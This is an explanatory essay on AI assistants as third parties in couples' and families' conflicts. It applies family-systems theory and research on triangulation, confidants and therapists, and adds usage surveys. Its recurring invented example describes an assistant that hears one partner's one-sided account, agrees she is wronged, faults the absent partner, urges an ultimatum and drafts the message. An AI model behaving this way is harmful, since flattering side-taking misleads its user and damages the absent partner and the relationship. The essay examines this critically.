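# AI assistants as third parties in human relationships and the risk of triangulation

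## What is triangulation, and when does an assistant count as a third party?

In family therapy, triangulation means managing tension between two people by drawing in a third instead of dealing with the tension directly. The American psychiatrist Murray Bowen built a theory of the family around it in the second half of the twentieth century, and therapists of several schools still use the idea. The third person is often a child, but a grandparent or a friend can also fill the role. People now also take their quarrels to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will readily offer an opinion about someone they have never heard from. Whether this makes an assistant a third party in the therapists' sense depends on what a third party does.

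In an invented example, Ben's mother phones to ask if she can stay for ten days, and Ben agrees before speaking to his partner, Ana. Ana tells him that he always puts his mother first. Ben answers that Ana would have objected to any dates. They go to bed without settling it. The next morning Ana describes the argument to an AI assistant and asks whether she is overreacting. She leaves out that her own sister stayed for a week in the autumn on much the same terms. The assistant replies that her feelings make sense, that Ben avoids hard conversations with his mother, and that Ana should tell him the visit is off until he shows her some respect. It also drafts a message to Ben.

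Three parties whose relations affect one another form a triad, and Ana, Ben and the assistant could form one. Ben is the absent party, because Ana describes him and he is not there to answer. The assistant has only her one-sided account, which may be honest and still leave out the sister. Because Ana consults it alone, it is a private assistant. It would be a shared assistant if she and Ben had asked it the question together, or if both used it in turn. If the assistant joins Ana against Ben in its reply, the two of them form a coalition, which takes more than being close.

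### What a third party makes possible

The idea that a third person changes a relationship is older than family therapy. The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, an essay published in English in 1902, that going from two members to three changes a group far more than going from three to four. With three members, two can outvote one, which is impossible in a pair. The third member also stands between the other two, both connecting and separating them. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, a later translation that covers the same ground, Simmel wrote that however close three people are, two of them sometimes regard the third as an intruder.

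The third party may act as a mediator or an arbitrator. A mediator carries each side's claims to the other without the anger, which stops each person's vehemence from provoking the other's and escalating the quarrel. For example, a friend of both Ana and Ben might tell Ana that Ben found it hard to refuse his mother on the phone, and tell Ben that Ana minded not being asked more than she minded the visit. Simmel noticed that each side also wants to win the mediator over, and because only good reasons will do that, each has to argue more objectively than it would face to face. A mediator leaves the decision to the pair, whereas an arbitrator makes it for them.

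All of this depends on the mediator hearing both people and being hard to persuade. Ana's assistant has heard only her side, and if it is easy to persuade, she is no longer under pressure to argue fairly.

The third party can also profit from the quarrel. Simmel called this role *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. Shoppers profit when sellers compete for them, and a small party in parliament profits when two large ones are evenly matched, because its few votes can decide the outcome. Simmel's example from the early church is the closest to an AI assistant. Bishops in disputes with each other turned for help to the bishop of Rome, who on principle took the side of whoever asked. Their opponents then had little choice but to ask as well, and over time Rome became the tribunal that settled such disputes. An assistant that backed whoever consulted it would give Ben a similar reason to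 consult it himself. Unlike the bishop of Rome, though, it could back him too, in a separate conversation that Ana would never see.

In a more sinister role, which requires intent, the third party starts a quarrel between the other two in order to rule them. According to Simmel, the Incas split a conquered people into two roughly equal halves and gave each a chief, one ranked slightly above the other, so that rivalry kept the chiefs from uniting against the Incas.

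Simmel does not treat coalition as a separate category, but it appears throughout his scheme. A household's only servant tends to attach himself to his employer, but if the employer hires a second, the two servants are likely to side with each other against the employer. Napoleon, as one of three consuls, needed to win over only one colleague to dominate the other. Family therapists later made this two-against-one arrangement a central concern.

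### How a triangle relieves tension without resolving it

Bowen's contribution was to describe how people move within a triad as tension rises and falls. *Triangles*, the Bowen Center's summary of his theory, starts from the claim that a pair is unstable and tolerates little tension before one member involves somebody else. Three people can tolerate more tension because it can shift among three relationships.

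In calm periods, two of the three people are comfortable insiders and the third is an outsider who would like to get in. When mild or moderate tension develops between the insiders, the more uncomfortable one moves closer to the outsider. The other insider is now left out and tries to get back in. The triangle then usually has two harmonious sides and one in conflict. Under severe tension, people prefer the outside position, so an insider may try to get the other two fighting and then watch. If one triangle cannot contain the tension, it spreads into others that share members with it, which Bowen's followers call interlocking triangles. Spreading the tension can steady the whole arrangement, but according to the summary, "nothing is resolved".

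The Bowen Center illustrates this with a couple, Michael and Martha, who are happy until a difficult pregnancy. Martha talks constantly about her fears of being a mother. Michael reassures her but privately starts to find her childish. After their daughter Amy is born, he comes home later, and Martha, who feels criticised, finds it easier to focus on Amy than to talk to him. Mother and daughter are now in the inside positions and Michael is outside. As Amy grows more demanding, she and Martha clash, and Michael sides with Martha by agreeing that Amy is the problem. The conflict then shifts to Michael and Amy. When he becomes too harsh, Martha defends Amy and the conflict shifts to the couple, leaving Amy in the comfortable outside position. Through all these shifts, Michael and Martha have not talked about what went wrong between them.

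Ana and Ben were already in a triangle with his mother before any assistant was involved. When Ben agreed the dates with his mother on the phone, the two of them were the insiders and Ana was the outsider. On the train, Ana finds an ally in the assistant, which creates a second triangle with Ben as the outsider. The two triangles interlock because they share one side, the relationship between Ana and Ben. Ana may well get off the train calmer, but the visit is still in the diary, and Ben still does not know that she was hurt more by not being asked than by the ten days.

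### When two join against one

Most of Bowen's triangles keep moving. The American family therapist Jay Haley was interested in a kind that sets hard. Frey (2019), in *Perverse Triangles in Family Systems Theory*, explains that a triangle is primarily any three-person subsystem of a family, while Haley's "perverse triangle" names one specific dysfunction. Di Blasio, in *Denied Coalitions*, sets out Haley's three conditions:

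- The three people are not peers. One belongs to a different generation or a different level of a hierarchy, as a parent does to a child or a manager to an employee.
- The person at one level forms a coalition with the person at the other level against a peer.
- If anyone asks about the coalition, its members deny it.

Suppose Ben and his mother agree on the phone that Ana is difficult about guests, plan the visit around her objections, and tell her, when she asks, that they never discuss her. This meets all three conditions. The denial matters because it makes it hard for Ana to defend herself against a complaint that everybody says does not exist.

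Haley also distinguished a coalition, in which two people act jointly against a third, from an alliance, in which they share an interest that has nothing to do with the third. For example, Ben and his mother may talk about her garden for an hour every Sunday without harming Ana. The distinction is useful well beyond families.

Salvador Minuchin, who developed structural family therapy, described what happens when quarrelling parents pull in a child. If the child joins one parent against the other, therapists call it a cross-generational coalition. In one sequence from *Structural Family Therapy* (1974), a father under stress attacks the mother, she seeks a coalition with their son, and the father responds by seeking one with the son too. In another, the parents attack each other and then both turn to controlling a misbehaving child.

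Later researchers have sorted these sequences into types. *Family coalitions and restrictive eating disorders in adolescence* (Criscuolo, Mensi and colleagues, 2026) lists three types that go back to Minuchin and his co-workers. It reserves "triangulation" for the type in which parents compete for the child, a narrower usage than Bowen's. The questionnaire used in *Interparental Conflict and Early Adolescent Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) divides detouring into two types and asks children what they do, or what happens to them, when their parents quarrel.

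| Form | What happens | What a child reports, in the questionnaire Wang and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| Stable coalition | The child is permanently on one parent's side against the other | Speaking up for only one parent |
| Competing demands for loyalty | Each parent calls on the child to take sides against the other | Siding sometimes with the mother, sometimes with the father |
| Detouring by attack | The parents cover up their conflict by uniting against the child as the problem | Parents getting angry with the child |
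| Detouring by support | The parents cover up their conflict by uniting in concern for the child | Getting more care than usual |

The idea behind detouring dates back to at least 1949, when the psychiatrist John Bowlby wrote that families bring a troubled child to a clinic, but the clinic usually has to treat tension within the whole family (quoted in Dallos, 2025, *Exploring attachment as a triadic process*).

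Minuchin reports a case in which researchers measured blood levels of free fatty acids, which rise under stress, in a nine-year-old boy with diabetes and his parents. The boy watched through a one-way mirror as his parents bickered, and his level rose almost twice as much as theirs. When he came into the room, each parent tried to draw him into a coalition against the other. Over the next half hour, the parents' levels fell back to normal while his stayed high. One family proves little about families in general, but the case illustrates the theory that involving a third person calms the pair and shifts the strain to that person.

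### Support, mediation and romance

Therapists disagree about whether triangles are always bad. In the interview *Philip Guerin on Bowenian Family Therapy*, the family therapist Philip Guerin says the concept implies dysfunction. *Family Triangles*, an article from the therapist directory GoodTherapy, describes some triangulation as normal and even healthy, such as when two children argue over a toy and fetch a parent to help. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If triangulation means bringing in a third party *instead of* dealing with the tension, the two children are not triangulating, because they both want the help, both hear it, and use it in their own relationship.

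Open mediation can therefore involve a third party as deeply as triangulation does without being triangulation. An assistant could mediate this way if Ana and Ben both knew about it and could both speak to it.

Ordinary support is harder to tell apart from a coalition, because the two often occur in the same conversation and can sound equally warm. The difference is whether the comfort comes with a case against somebody. Suppose Ana phones a friend and says she had a miserable evening, and the friend says it sounds exhausting. That is an alliance in Haley's sense, since the friend can sympathize without Ben being in the wrong, and the sympathy may even put Ana in a better state to talk to him. If the friend says "that sounds like Ben", the tone is just as warm, but the comfort now includes a case against him.

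Romantic attachment to a chatbot is also a different problem. If Ana fell in love with a companion program, Ben could end up in the outside position of a triangle in Bowen's broad sense, much as Michael did when Martha turned her attention to Amy. But the program would be his rival for Ana's attention even if it never mentioned him, whereas the assistant on the train advises her about him. A companion chatbot can fill both roles if it starts commenting on its user's partner, and those comments then raise the same question as Ana's assistant does.

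### A test for assistants

These distinctions suggest a working test. An assistant counts as a third party to a quarrel only when it interprets the absent party or advises on how to treat them, and its contribution also strengthens one person's position against the other.

Correcting the spelling in Ana's message to Ben meets neither part. If she asks whether their lease allows a guest for ten days and learns that the limit is seven, her position is stronger, but the assistant hasn't interpreted Ben or given advice about him. She could have learned the same thing from a copy of the lease. If she asks what Ben might have been thinking, and the assistant replies that people often find it hard to refuse a parent on the phone and that she could ask him, it has interpreted Ben without strengthening her position against him. The reply on the train meets both parts because it contains a theory of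 Ben's character and an ultimatum to go with it.

The test is harder to apply to editing. Ana might ask only for a change of style, such as a firmer version of her own draft. If the assistant changes "I was upset that you didn't ask me" to "you showed no respect for me", it has added an accusation that Ana hadn't made. The test therefore has to be applied to the text the assistant returns, however the request was described.

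"Strengthens" also needs a point of comparison, and the natural one is Ana's position before she asked. If she already thinks Ben is selfish and the reply merely agrees, it adds nothing new to the argument, but she can now tell herself, or Ben, that she isn't the only one who thinks so. Simmel's small parliamentary party likewise added only its support, which was enough to decide the outcome when the two sides were even.

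A reply can meet the test without being wrong. If Ben had threatened Ana, a reply that called it a threat and helped her get somewhere safe would meet both parts of the test and still be a good reply. A single reply also does not amount to triangulation, because the word "instead" in the definition means that the assistant must take the place of direct conversation. If Ana puts the phone away and talks to Ben about the problem that evening, the assistant has taken her side without replacing their conversation. The assistant begins to replace that conversation if she sends the draft, pastes his answer back into the chat, and replies with the next draft it writes.

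### Where the analogy is weak

Haley's first condition doesn't obviously apply to an assistant, which has no place in the family and belongs to no generation. That doesn't necessarily rule it out as a third party, since therapists are outsiders too. Minuchin called the therapist's arrival "a massive intervention in itself", one that turns family and therapist into a new system, and thought that the therapist's influence continues after the therapist has left. But a family therapist normally enters with the family's knowledge and works with the whole group even when seeing one member, whereas Ana's assistant has dealt with only one member of the household.

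A more serious difficulty is that an assistant has no stake in the relationship. In the Bowen Center's account, people move around the triangle because being the odd one out is hard to bear. An assistant need not experience anything comparable when Ana closes the app. It won't try to get back in, and it isn't harmed as the diabetic boy was, so any movement has to come from the two people. That could make an assistant less disruptive than a jealous mother-in-law. But it could also make the coalition more stable, since a human confidant eventually gets tired of hearing about Ben, or remembers the sister's visit and brings it up. Both possibilities are inferences from the theory, not observations of couples.

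Simmel's categories also need to be applied with care. Profiting from a quarrel requires an interest in it, and dividing two people in order to rule them requires a plan. The company behind an assistant may gain when Ana keeps coming back, but that does not show that the assistant wants anything. Having no stake does not make the assistant neutral either. Simmel thought one way a third party could be impartial was to be equally distant from both sides. An assistant seems to meet that condition because it is a stranger to both Ana and Ben, but it has heard from only one of them.

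When applied to an assistant, "coalition" therefore describes a reply's effect on the balance between two people, not a motive behind it. The word leaves open whether the assistant can take a side at all. The difference between effect and motive is hard for Ben to see when he opens the message at work and starts answering an argument that Ana made with the assistant's help.

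## How harmful is triangulation among people?

Most research on the harm from triangulation is about children whose parents draw them into quarrels. A smaller literature covers adults who take a quarrel to someone outside it, such as a friend or a therapist, which is closer to what Ana did on the train. In both, outcomes tend to be worse when the third party takes sides, though usually only modestly. It is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the third party and how much from the quarrel itself.

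### How researchers measure it

Most studies rely on questionnaires in which children, parents or both rate how true each statement is, or how often the situation it describes happens. Fosco and Grych (2008), in *Emotional, Cognitive, and Family Systems Mediators of Children's Adjustment to Interparental Conflict*, collected answers from mothers, fathers and children. In *Problematic Internet Use in Adolescents from Divorced Families*, only the adolescents answered, using a twelve-item scale.

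| Statement | Who answers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel like I have to take sides when my parents have a disagreement" | Child | Fosco and Grych |
| "My spouse uses our child to get back at me" | Parent | Fosco and Grych |
| "Become angry with child when really angry with partner" | Parent | Fosco and Grych |
| "I feel caught between my parents" | Adolescent | *Problematic Internet Use in Adolescents from Divorced Families* |
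| "My mom says bad things about my dad" | Adolescent | *Problematic Internet Use in Adolescents from Divorced Families* |
| "When my parents quarrel, I often calm them down" | Adolescent | Wang and colleagues |

A single triangulation score often combines quite different experiences. A child can feel caught between parents who have never asked for help, and a child who calms their parents down may have volunteered to do so.

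It also captures a lot of ordinary family life. Fosco and Grych recruited families through schools rather than clinics, and about three-quarters of the children reported getting involved in their parents' conflicts at least occasionally. About 53% said they sometimes stepped in on their own initiative, and 37% felt they had taken sides at least some of the time. The children's answers were also not very consistent. The scale's reliability was .58, where 1 means the items agree perfectly and researchers usually hope for at least .70.

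### Children in the middle

Fosco and Grych studied 150 two-parent families with children aged 8 to 12 in a Midwestern American city. Each couple spent ten minutes on camera trying to settle a disagreement about raising their child, with the child in the room. Trained observers later rated how hostile each discussion was. The families also filled in questionnaires about the parents' conflicts, triangulation and the child's problems. The researchers compared four ways that conflict between parents might affect a child: feeling threatened, blaming oneself, becoming distressed, and being triangulated.

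Psychologists divide children's problems into internalizing ones, such as anxiety and withdrawal, and externalizing ones, such as aggression and defiance. Triangulation correlated at .45 with the externalizing problems that parents reported and at .29 with the internalizing ones. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two measures don't tend to rise or fall together. If we split the children in half on each measure, and both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .45 means that about 65 of every 100 children in the more triangulated half are also in the half with more externalizing problems. With no correlation, the number would be 50. For internalizing problems it is about 59, so there are many exceptions.

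When the researchers put all four routes into one statistical model, triangulation still predicted externalizing problems, with a coefficient of .36. With the other routes held constant, a child who scored one standard deviation higher on triangulation would score about a third of a standard deviation higher on externalizing problems. The coefficient for internalizing problems was only .04. Self-blame and distress predicted both kinds of problem, while feeling threatened predicted only internalizing problems.

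Children whose parents drew them into their arguments were more likely to act out than to withdraw. Fosco and Grych suggest that some children develop habits that help break up their parents' arguments, and hostile behaviour may be one of these habits. This fits Minuchin's description of parents who stop attacking each other to deal with a misbehaving child.

The form of triangulation also matters. Wang and colleagues measured five forms in 761 Chinese adolescents with an average age of nearly 13. Stable coalitions, competing demands for loyalty, and detouring by attack each statistically accounted for part of the link between parents' conflict and the adolescents' depressive symptoms. Detouring by support did not, and neither did parentification, in which a child takes on a caring role towards the parents. Adolescents whose parents fought more reported less parentification. Wang and colleagues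 point to Confucian culture, in which family harmony is a shared duty, so calming one's parents may give an adolescent a sense of worth.

In all three forms that showed the link, one person is against another, while in the other two the child gives or receives care. This suggests that the harm lies less in a third person's involvement than in the coalition, though the evidence comes from questionnaires that adolescents in one city completed in about half an hour.

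Many researchers study a narrower experience called "feeling caught", in which children feel that loyalty to one parent means disloyalty to the other. Across 26 studies with 8,061 participants, the average correlation between feeling caught and the quality of the child's relationship with their parents is −.22. If children were split into halves on each measure, about 57 of every 100 in the half who feel more caught would be in the half with worse relationships, compared with 43 of every 100 in the other half. The correlation varies between populations, from almost zero to about −.40. It is similar for adolescents and young adults, and does not clearly differ between divorced and intact families.

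Feeling caught may also help explain how parents' treatment of each other affects their children. In *Feeling caught as a mediator of co-parental communication*, Schrodt and Shimkowski surveyed 493 young adults. In intact families, feeling caught linked both supportive and antagonistic communication between parents about parenting to their children's mental health symptoms and satisfaction with their mothers.

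The largest body of data on divorce shows a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis on interparental conflict, parenting, and child adjustment in divorced families* (2020) combined 2,257 correlations from 115 samples, covering 24,854 families. The correlations between the parents' conflict, their parenting and the child's adjustment were mostly statistically significant but small. The analysis identified role diffusion, a blurring of the line between a parent's role and a child's, as one route from conflict to children's problems and a particular risk when divorced parents are in conflict. Role diffusion is broader than triangulation, but confiding in a child about the other parent is an example of both.

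### Is it the triangle or the quarrel?

Parents who fight badly may be more likely to pull their children in, and bad fights can upset even children who stay out of them. *The Interparental Relationship* (van Eldik, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) combined 169 studies of children's problems and 61 of their reactions to parental conflict. Hostility between parents was especially associated with externalizing problems. For other areas of children's functioning, disengaged and unconstructive behaviour carried risks similar to those of hostility. A child could therefore suffer from weeks of silence at dinner even if neither parent asks them to take sides. Most of the associations also lasted over time.

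Conflict between the parents could also explain everything that researchers have linked to triangulation, and the two are hard to separate. In Fosco and Grych, triangulation correlated at .80 with the conflict that parents reported. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because the same parents answered both sets of questions, partly on the same questionnaire. When trained observers rated the conflict instead, the correlation fell to .29. In the statistical model, the path from conflict to triangulation was .94, close to the maximum. With the two so closely linked, some of the model's estimated effect of triangulation may be due to the conflict.

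The outcome measures have the same weakness. Triangulation was correlated with the problems parents reported in their children, but not significantly with the problems children reported themselves. Parents also supplied two of the three scores in the triangulation measure. After a hard month, a mother may judge her marriage, her husband's use of their child, and the child's behaviour more harshly, which would produce a correlation even if none of the three affected the others.

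*Exposure to marital conflict* comes closer to a direct test. For boys, parents involving the child in their conflicts predicted externalizing problems when analysed alone. When all six kinds of conflict behaviour were analysed together, verbal aggression, poor cooperation, and a pattern of avoiding conflict or giving in still predicted these problems, but involving the child did not. For girls, involving the child was not a significant predictor even alone. This counts against a strong separate effect of triangulation but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because it is hard to separate the effects of behaviours that usually occur together in a regression.

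A child's problems may also lead to triangulation. A defiant child gives parents more to argue about and is more likely to be drawn into their arguments. Fosco and Grych tested a model in which the child's problems came first, and it fitted their data less well than their original model. But they collected the data at one point in time and acknowledge that such data cannot establish which came first.

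This evidence partly supports Bowen's theory. Conflict and triangulation rise together, as the theory predicts, and the person drawn in tends to fare worse. The theory's most distinctive claim is that involving a third person relieves tension between the first two. A questionnaire about how often a child takes sides can't confirm that, because it doesn't record the parents' tension before and after the child gets involved. Minuchin's blood tests recorded something like this, but for only one family.

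Fosco and Grych also tested a model in which triangulation comes first and makes a conflict more frightening and upsetting for the child. That model fitted the data adequately, but the one with four separate routes fitted better. Triangulation had no significant link with how upset the children were after watching their parents disagree. A reader can reasonably treat a parent-child coalition as a warning sign and a plausible cause of behaviour problems without accepting the rest of Bowen's account.

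### Confidants who take your side

The study closest to Ana's situation involves no children. *Validation of Negativity* (Lemay, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when people tell someone close to them about a conflict with someone else. For example, a woman argues with a colleague and tells her husband about it that evening. He hears only her side, and he wants to be a good partner.

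According to Lemay and colleagues, a confidant who feels close to the speaker wants to be responsive, and therefore agrees that the adversary behaved badly. This agreement feels caring to the speaker, who goes on confiding in the same person. But it also leads the speaker to see the adversary as a worse person, become less willing to forgive, and feel less committed to their relationship.

*The dark side of supportive relationships*, by Lemay and Michele Gelfand in The Conversation, gives figures for this pattern. Of the people whose partners took their side, 56% reported avoiding the adversary, compared with 19% of those whose partners did not. The first group was also more likely to try to live as if the adversary didn't exist (41% versus 15%) and to want to see the adversary "hurt and miserable" (20% versus 6%).

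These gaps look large beside the correlations for children, but they do not isolate the effect of the partner's response. Someone with a truly vicious colleague is likely to get more sympathy and also has better reason to stay away. Three of the seven studies by Lemay and colleagues were experiments, which let researchers vary the confidant's response independently of how badly the adversary behaved. The experiments supported the model, as did three surveys and an observational study of people's behaviour. Together, these studies are the best evidence in this area that taking someone's side changes how they see the absent party.

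The findings also resemble Bowen's description of triangulation as relieving tension without resolving the conflict. Lemay and colleagues add that the pattern may continue because people reward the confidants who make their conflicts worse.

In these studies the adversary was outside the close relationship, but Ana's adversary is Ben, her partner. She has more to lose by cutting him off, so she may resist a friend's low opinion of him. But she also can't easily avoid him, so if she came to see him more harshly, it would affect her every evening at home. Murphy et al. (2020), in *Network interference negatively predicts relationship quality and mental health in dating couples*, found that couples had poorer relationships when people around them interfered more. Friends may have damaged those relationships, or they may have spoken up because they could see that the relationships were bad.

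A confidant still has good reason to offer sympathy. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes experiments in which students thought about something that had made them angry and then talked to an experimenter. Their mood returned to normal when the experimenter validated their feelings, but generally kept getting worse when the experimenter dismissed those feelings. Cheavens, one of the researchers, argues that validation helps people "stay curious" when they deal with others.

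The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of validation. The experimenters at Ohio State validated the students' emotions, whereas the confidants in the research by Lemay and colleagues agreed with a negative view of another person. In The Conversation, Lemay and Gelfand recommend only the first kind. They advise letting the person vent and showing some empathy, then helping them to look at the conflict from the other side.

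### Therapists who take sides

Unlike friends, therapists have professional reasons to be careful about taking sides, but they don't always manage it. *Relationship‐undermining statements by psychotherapists* (Doherty and Harris, 2022) surveyed 101 people who had gone to individual therapy with a relationship problem. It asked whether the therapist had suggested, for example, that the partner would never change, had bad motives or had a personality disorder, or that the couple would do best to break up. Such remarks were common. Clients who reported more of them also reported worse outcomes for their relationships and tended to leave therapy sooner.

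A therapist in this position, like Ana's assistant, hears from only one member of the couple. The Family Institute warns that a therapist can take a side even by asking a question, if it implies that the partner is trying to control the client. It also points out that people who blame the whole problem on their partner, or on themselves, cannot take shared responsibility for it. If Ana's therapist helped her see Ben as the problem, she would have less reason to think about her sister's visit.

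Therapists can take sides even when they see a couple together. Among 270 people who had been to couple therapy, 40% recalled the therapist making at least one undermining statement. The most common, recalled by 28%, was a fairly mild suggestion to try individual therapy instead. But 14% said the therapist had told one partner that the other had a personality problem causing serious trouble in the relationship. That comes close to a coalition against the other partner, who may never hear about it.

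All these figures depend on clients' memories, and people whose relationships ended may remember a therapist's pessimism more clearly than people who stayed together. Some of the pessimistic therapists may also have been right, since therapists will make gloomier remarks about a couple close to separating than about a couple who are recovering. Encouraging a client to leave is sometimes good advice, especially when the relationship is dangerous. The surveys show that clients often recall such remarks and that the remarks are associated with poor outcomes, but they can't show how many relationships would have lasted if the therapist had said something else.

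Research on the bond between therapists and clients also bears on this question. Here an "alliance" means that a client and therapist agree on the aims and methods of treatment and have a good emotional bond, not that they have joined against anyone. *Alliance in Couple and Family Therapy*, by Friedlander, Escudero and colleagues, combined 24 studies with 1,416 clients and found a correlation of .26 between the strength of the alliance and the results of treatment, including whether clients stayed. A later meta-analysis by the same group covered 40 samples and found a correlation of .297, as three of its members reported in Psychotherapy Bulletin. If cases were divided in half by the strength of the alliance, a correlation of this size would mean that about 60 of every 100 cases in the stronger half also had outcomes in the better half.

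Therapy with couples and families is difficult because the therapist has several alliances at once, and each member can see the others' alliances forming. A split alliance occurs when one member has a much stronger bond with the therapist than another does. In the later meta-analysis, more unequal alliances were associated with worse outcomes. The alliance among the family members, meaning their shared sense of purpose in the therapy, predicted the outcome better than any individual's bond with the therapist. A therapist who gets Ana and Ben to agree on what they are trying to fix could therefore help the couple more than one whom Ana adores.

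Split alliances are common in family therapy. *Toward a broader understanding of split alliances in family therapy* followed 156 Spanish families in treatment for child maltreatment and found a split between the adults and the young person in 27.7% of sessions. *Alliance discrepancies in home based family treatment* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which differences in alliance contributed to families dropping out.

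But a therapist who leans towards one partner does not appear to do lasting damage if the split is temporary. *Split Alliance and Relationship Satisfaction in Couples Therapy* (Yetter, 2026) used records from 1,149 couples who had rated their bond with the therapist at every session. Couples whose alliance split and later recovered ended therapy about as satisfied with their relationship as couples who never had a split. Only those who still had a split at the end were significantly less satisfied. Therapists may have repaired the splits that recovered, or those couples may have been easier to help.

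### Third parties who help

Couples and families also benefit from outsiders, and some of the evidence comes from the same studies that document harm. Wang and colleagues asked adolescents to rate how much support they got from their grandparents, using statements such as "I can discuss my problems with my grandparents". Where that support was stronger, parental conflict and competing demands for loyalty were both less strongly linked to depressive symptoms. A grandparent can give this kind of support without siding with either parent against the other.

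Even an imagined third party can help. *Want less conflict in your relationship?* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes a survey of 716 Americans who were living with their partners in May 2020. Those who regularly took a neutral outsider's view of their disagreements reported less conflict. Calmer couples may find this easier to do, so the survey doesn't prove that the habit works. But it suggests that a useful outsider might provide a neutral view. If Ana pictured somebody who liked both her and Ben, she would probably have to mention her sister's visit.

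### What carries over to software

None of these studies involved an AI assistant, and the evidence on children is the least applicable to one. It measures what happens to the third person, who depends on both of the people quarrelling. An assistant doesn't depend on them as a child does. The harm in Ana's case would fall on her, on Ben or on their relationship, and the correlations for children don't measure that. They are relevant when a real child is one of the people in the triangle. Wang and colleagues' distinction between involvement and opposition applies more readily to assistants, because it concerns what the third party does in the quarrel.

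The research on confidants applies better to assistants, though only in part. In the process Lemay and colleagues describe, the confidant first feels close to the speaker and wants to be responsive. Their studies don't show that an assistant feels this way. The later steps depend on the speaker, who hears agreement, takes it as support and thinks worse of the absent party. These steps could follow just as they do with a human friend, even if the assistant agrees for some other reason. The effect could also be weaker if Ana gives less weight to sympathy from a program, or stronger if she thinks a program has no reason to flatter her. Only experiments with assistants can show which of these happens.

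The comparison with therapy is the most worrying one. A couple therapist who has started to side with Ana can notice Ben folding his arms and spend the next session regaining his trust. A therapist who sees Ana alone can't do that, but may at least know how easy it is to mistake one person's account for the full story, and can suggest that Ben come along. A private assistant may be able to suggest the same. But if it has already taken Ana's side, Ben isn't there to object, and the split can last as long as she keeps the conversation to herself.

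## How do AI assistants enter couples and families?

An AI assistant can take up at least seven positions in a couple or family, which differ mainly in who knows it is there and whose account it receives. If Ben doesn't know that Ana asked an assistant a question, he can't object to what it told her. He would have a better chance to object if she read him the reply, and a better one still if they had asked the assistant together.

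| Position | What the assistant does | Who knows it is there | Whose account it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adviser | Tells one person what to make of a conflict or what to do about it | Usually only that person | That person's |
| Interpreter | Explains what the other person's message means | Usually only the person who pastes the message in | The user's, plus whichever of the absent party's words the user selects |
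| Ghostwriter | Drafts or rewrites what one person sends to the other | The sender, and the recipient if told or suspicious | The sender's |
| Quoted authority | Supplies an opinion that one person cites against the other | Both, once one of them cites it | Usually only that of the person citing it |
| Shared mediator | Helps two people talk to each other | Both | Both people's, if both feel free to speak |
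| Household device | Answers whoever speaks to it at home | Everyone who lives there, though perhaps not guests | That of whoever is speaking |
| Monitor | Scans someone's messages or recordings and reports on them | Whoever set it up, and sometimes the person it watches | Nobody's in full: it gets raw material, plus instructions from whoever set it up |

An assistant can move between roles within a day. Ana's assistant was a private adviser when she asked whether she was overreacting, and a ghostwriter when it drafted her message. If she tells Ben that evening that even the AI thinks he avoids hard conversations with his mother, the assistant becomes a quoted authority. Its view is still based only on her account, even though Ben now knows she consulted it.

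### How many people ask for advice

The best figures concern private advice and don't count quarrels separately. On 29 November 2026 The New York Times reported that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and that nearly half of those, or about 7% of all conversations, concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. An OpenAI employee gave the newspaper the internal document containing these figures, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI has not published them, so outsiders can't check what it counted as life advice. Interpersonal problems can also involve a boss or a neighbour, so the share about partners and relatives is probably smaller. Faisal also gives a lower figure for personal guidance, about 6%, from Anthropic's review of its assistant Claude.

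OpenAI's published usage data can't confirm the internal figure of 15%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from personal accounts, which a program sorts by topic one at a time, whereas the 15% refers to whole conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found that practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026, but this category includes tutoring and fitness questions. Requests for help composing personal messages count as writing, so Ana's request for a draft would too, although the whole conversation was about Ben.

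Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and YouGov surveyed 1,126 adult citizens in June. A May poll in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covered only people who use AI for social or personal purposes. They make up 27% of online American adults, and some of them use it only for amusement.

| Pollster | What people reported | Share |
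|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ever using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults |
| YouGov | Having confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they had not told anyone else | 13% of adult citizens |
| YouGov | Having hidden how much they use AI from a partner or family member | 9% of adult citizens |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Asking AI for advice on personal matters, such as relationships or life choices, in the past six months | 38% of social or personal users |
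| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Having used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships | 29% of social or personal users |

The 38% works out to about 10% of online adults, which is close to Pew's result even though the questions differ, and the 29% to about 8%. These are shares of people, many of whom may have asked only once or twice, so they can't be compared with the share of ChatGPT conversations.

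Small changes in wording change what these results seem to show. The headline of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* leaves out "or advice", so it describes a young man who once asked a chatbot how to apologise to his sister as getting emotional support. The same breakdown puts the share at 13% for people aged 30 to 49 and 2% for those 65 and over. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) reports that 23% of adults under 30 confided in a chatbot "before telling a person", which implies that they told someone later, but YouGov's wording does not imply this.

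Pew also asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their relationships with other people. Most (72%) said neither, while 13% said help and 15% said hurt. In a couple like Ana and Ben, the survey would record Ana's opinion of the effect, but not Ben's unless he also uses a chatbot.

### When only one partner knows

Some people prefer an assistant because nobody else will hear what they tell it. One woman told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that she and her boyfriend argue about how often to have sex. She never discusses this with her friends, but she writes about it to ChatGPT, which validates her feelings "with reasoning". People may also hide their use of an assistant because they expect disapproval. The Next Web reports that in a survey of 3,500 users of the dating app Hily, 70% of the Gen Z respondents ruled out dating anyone who depends on AI to work out their own emotions.

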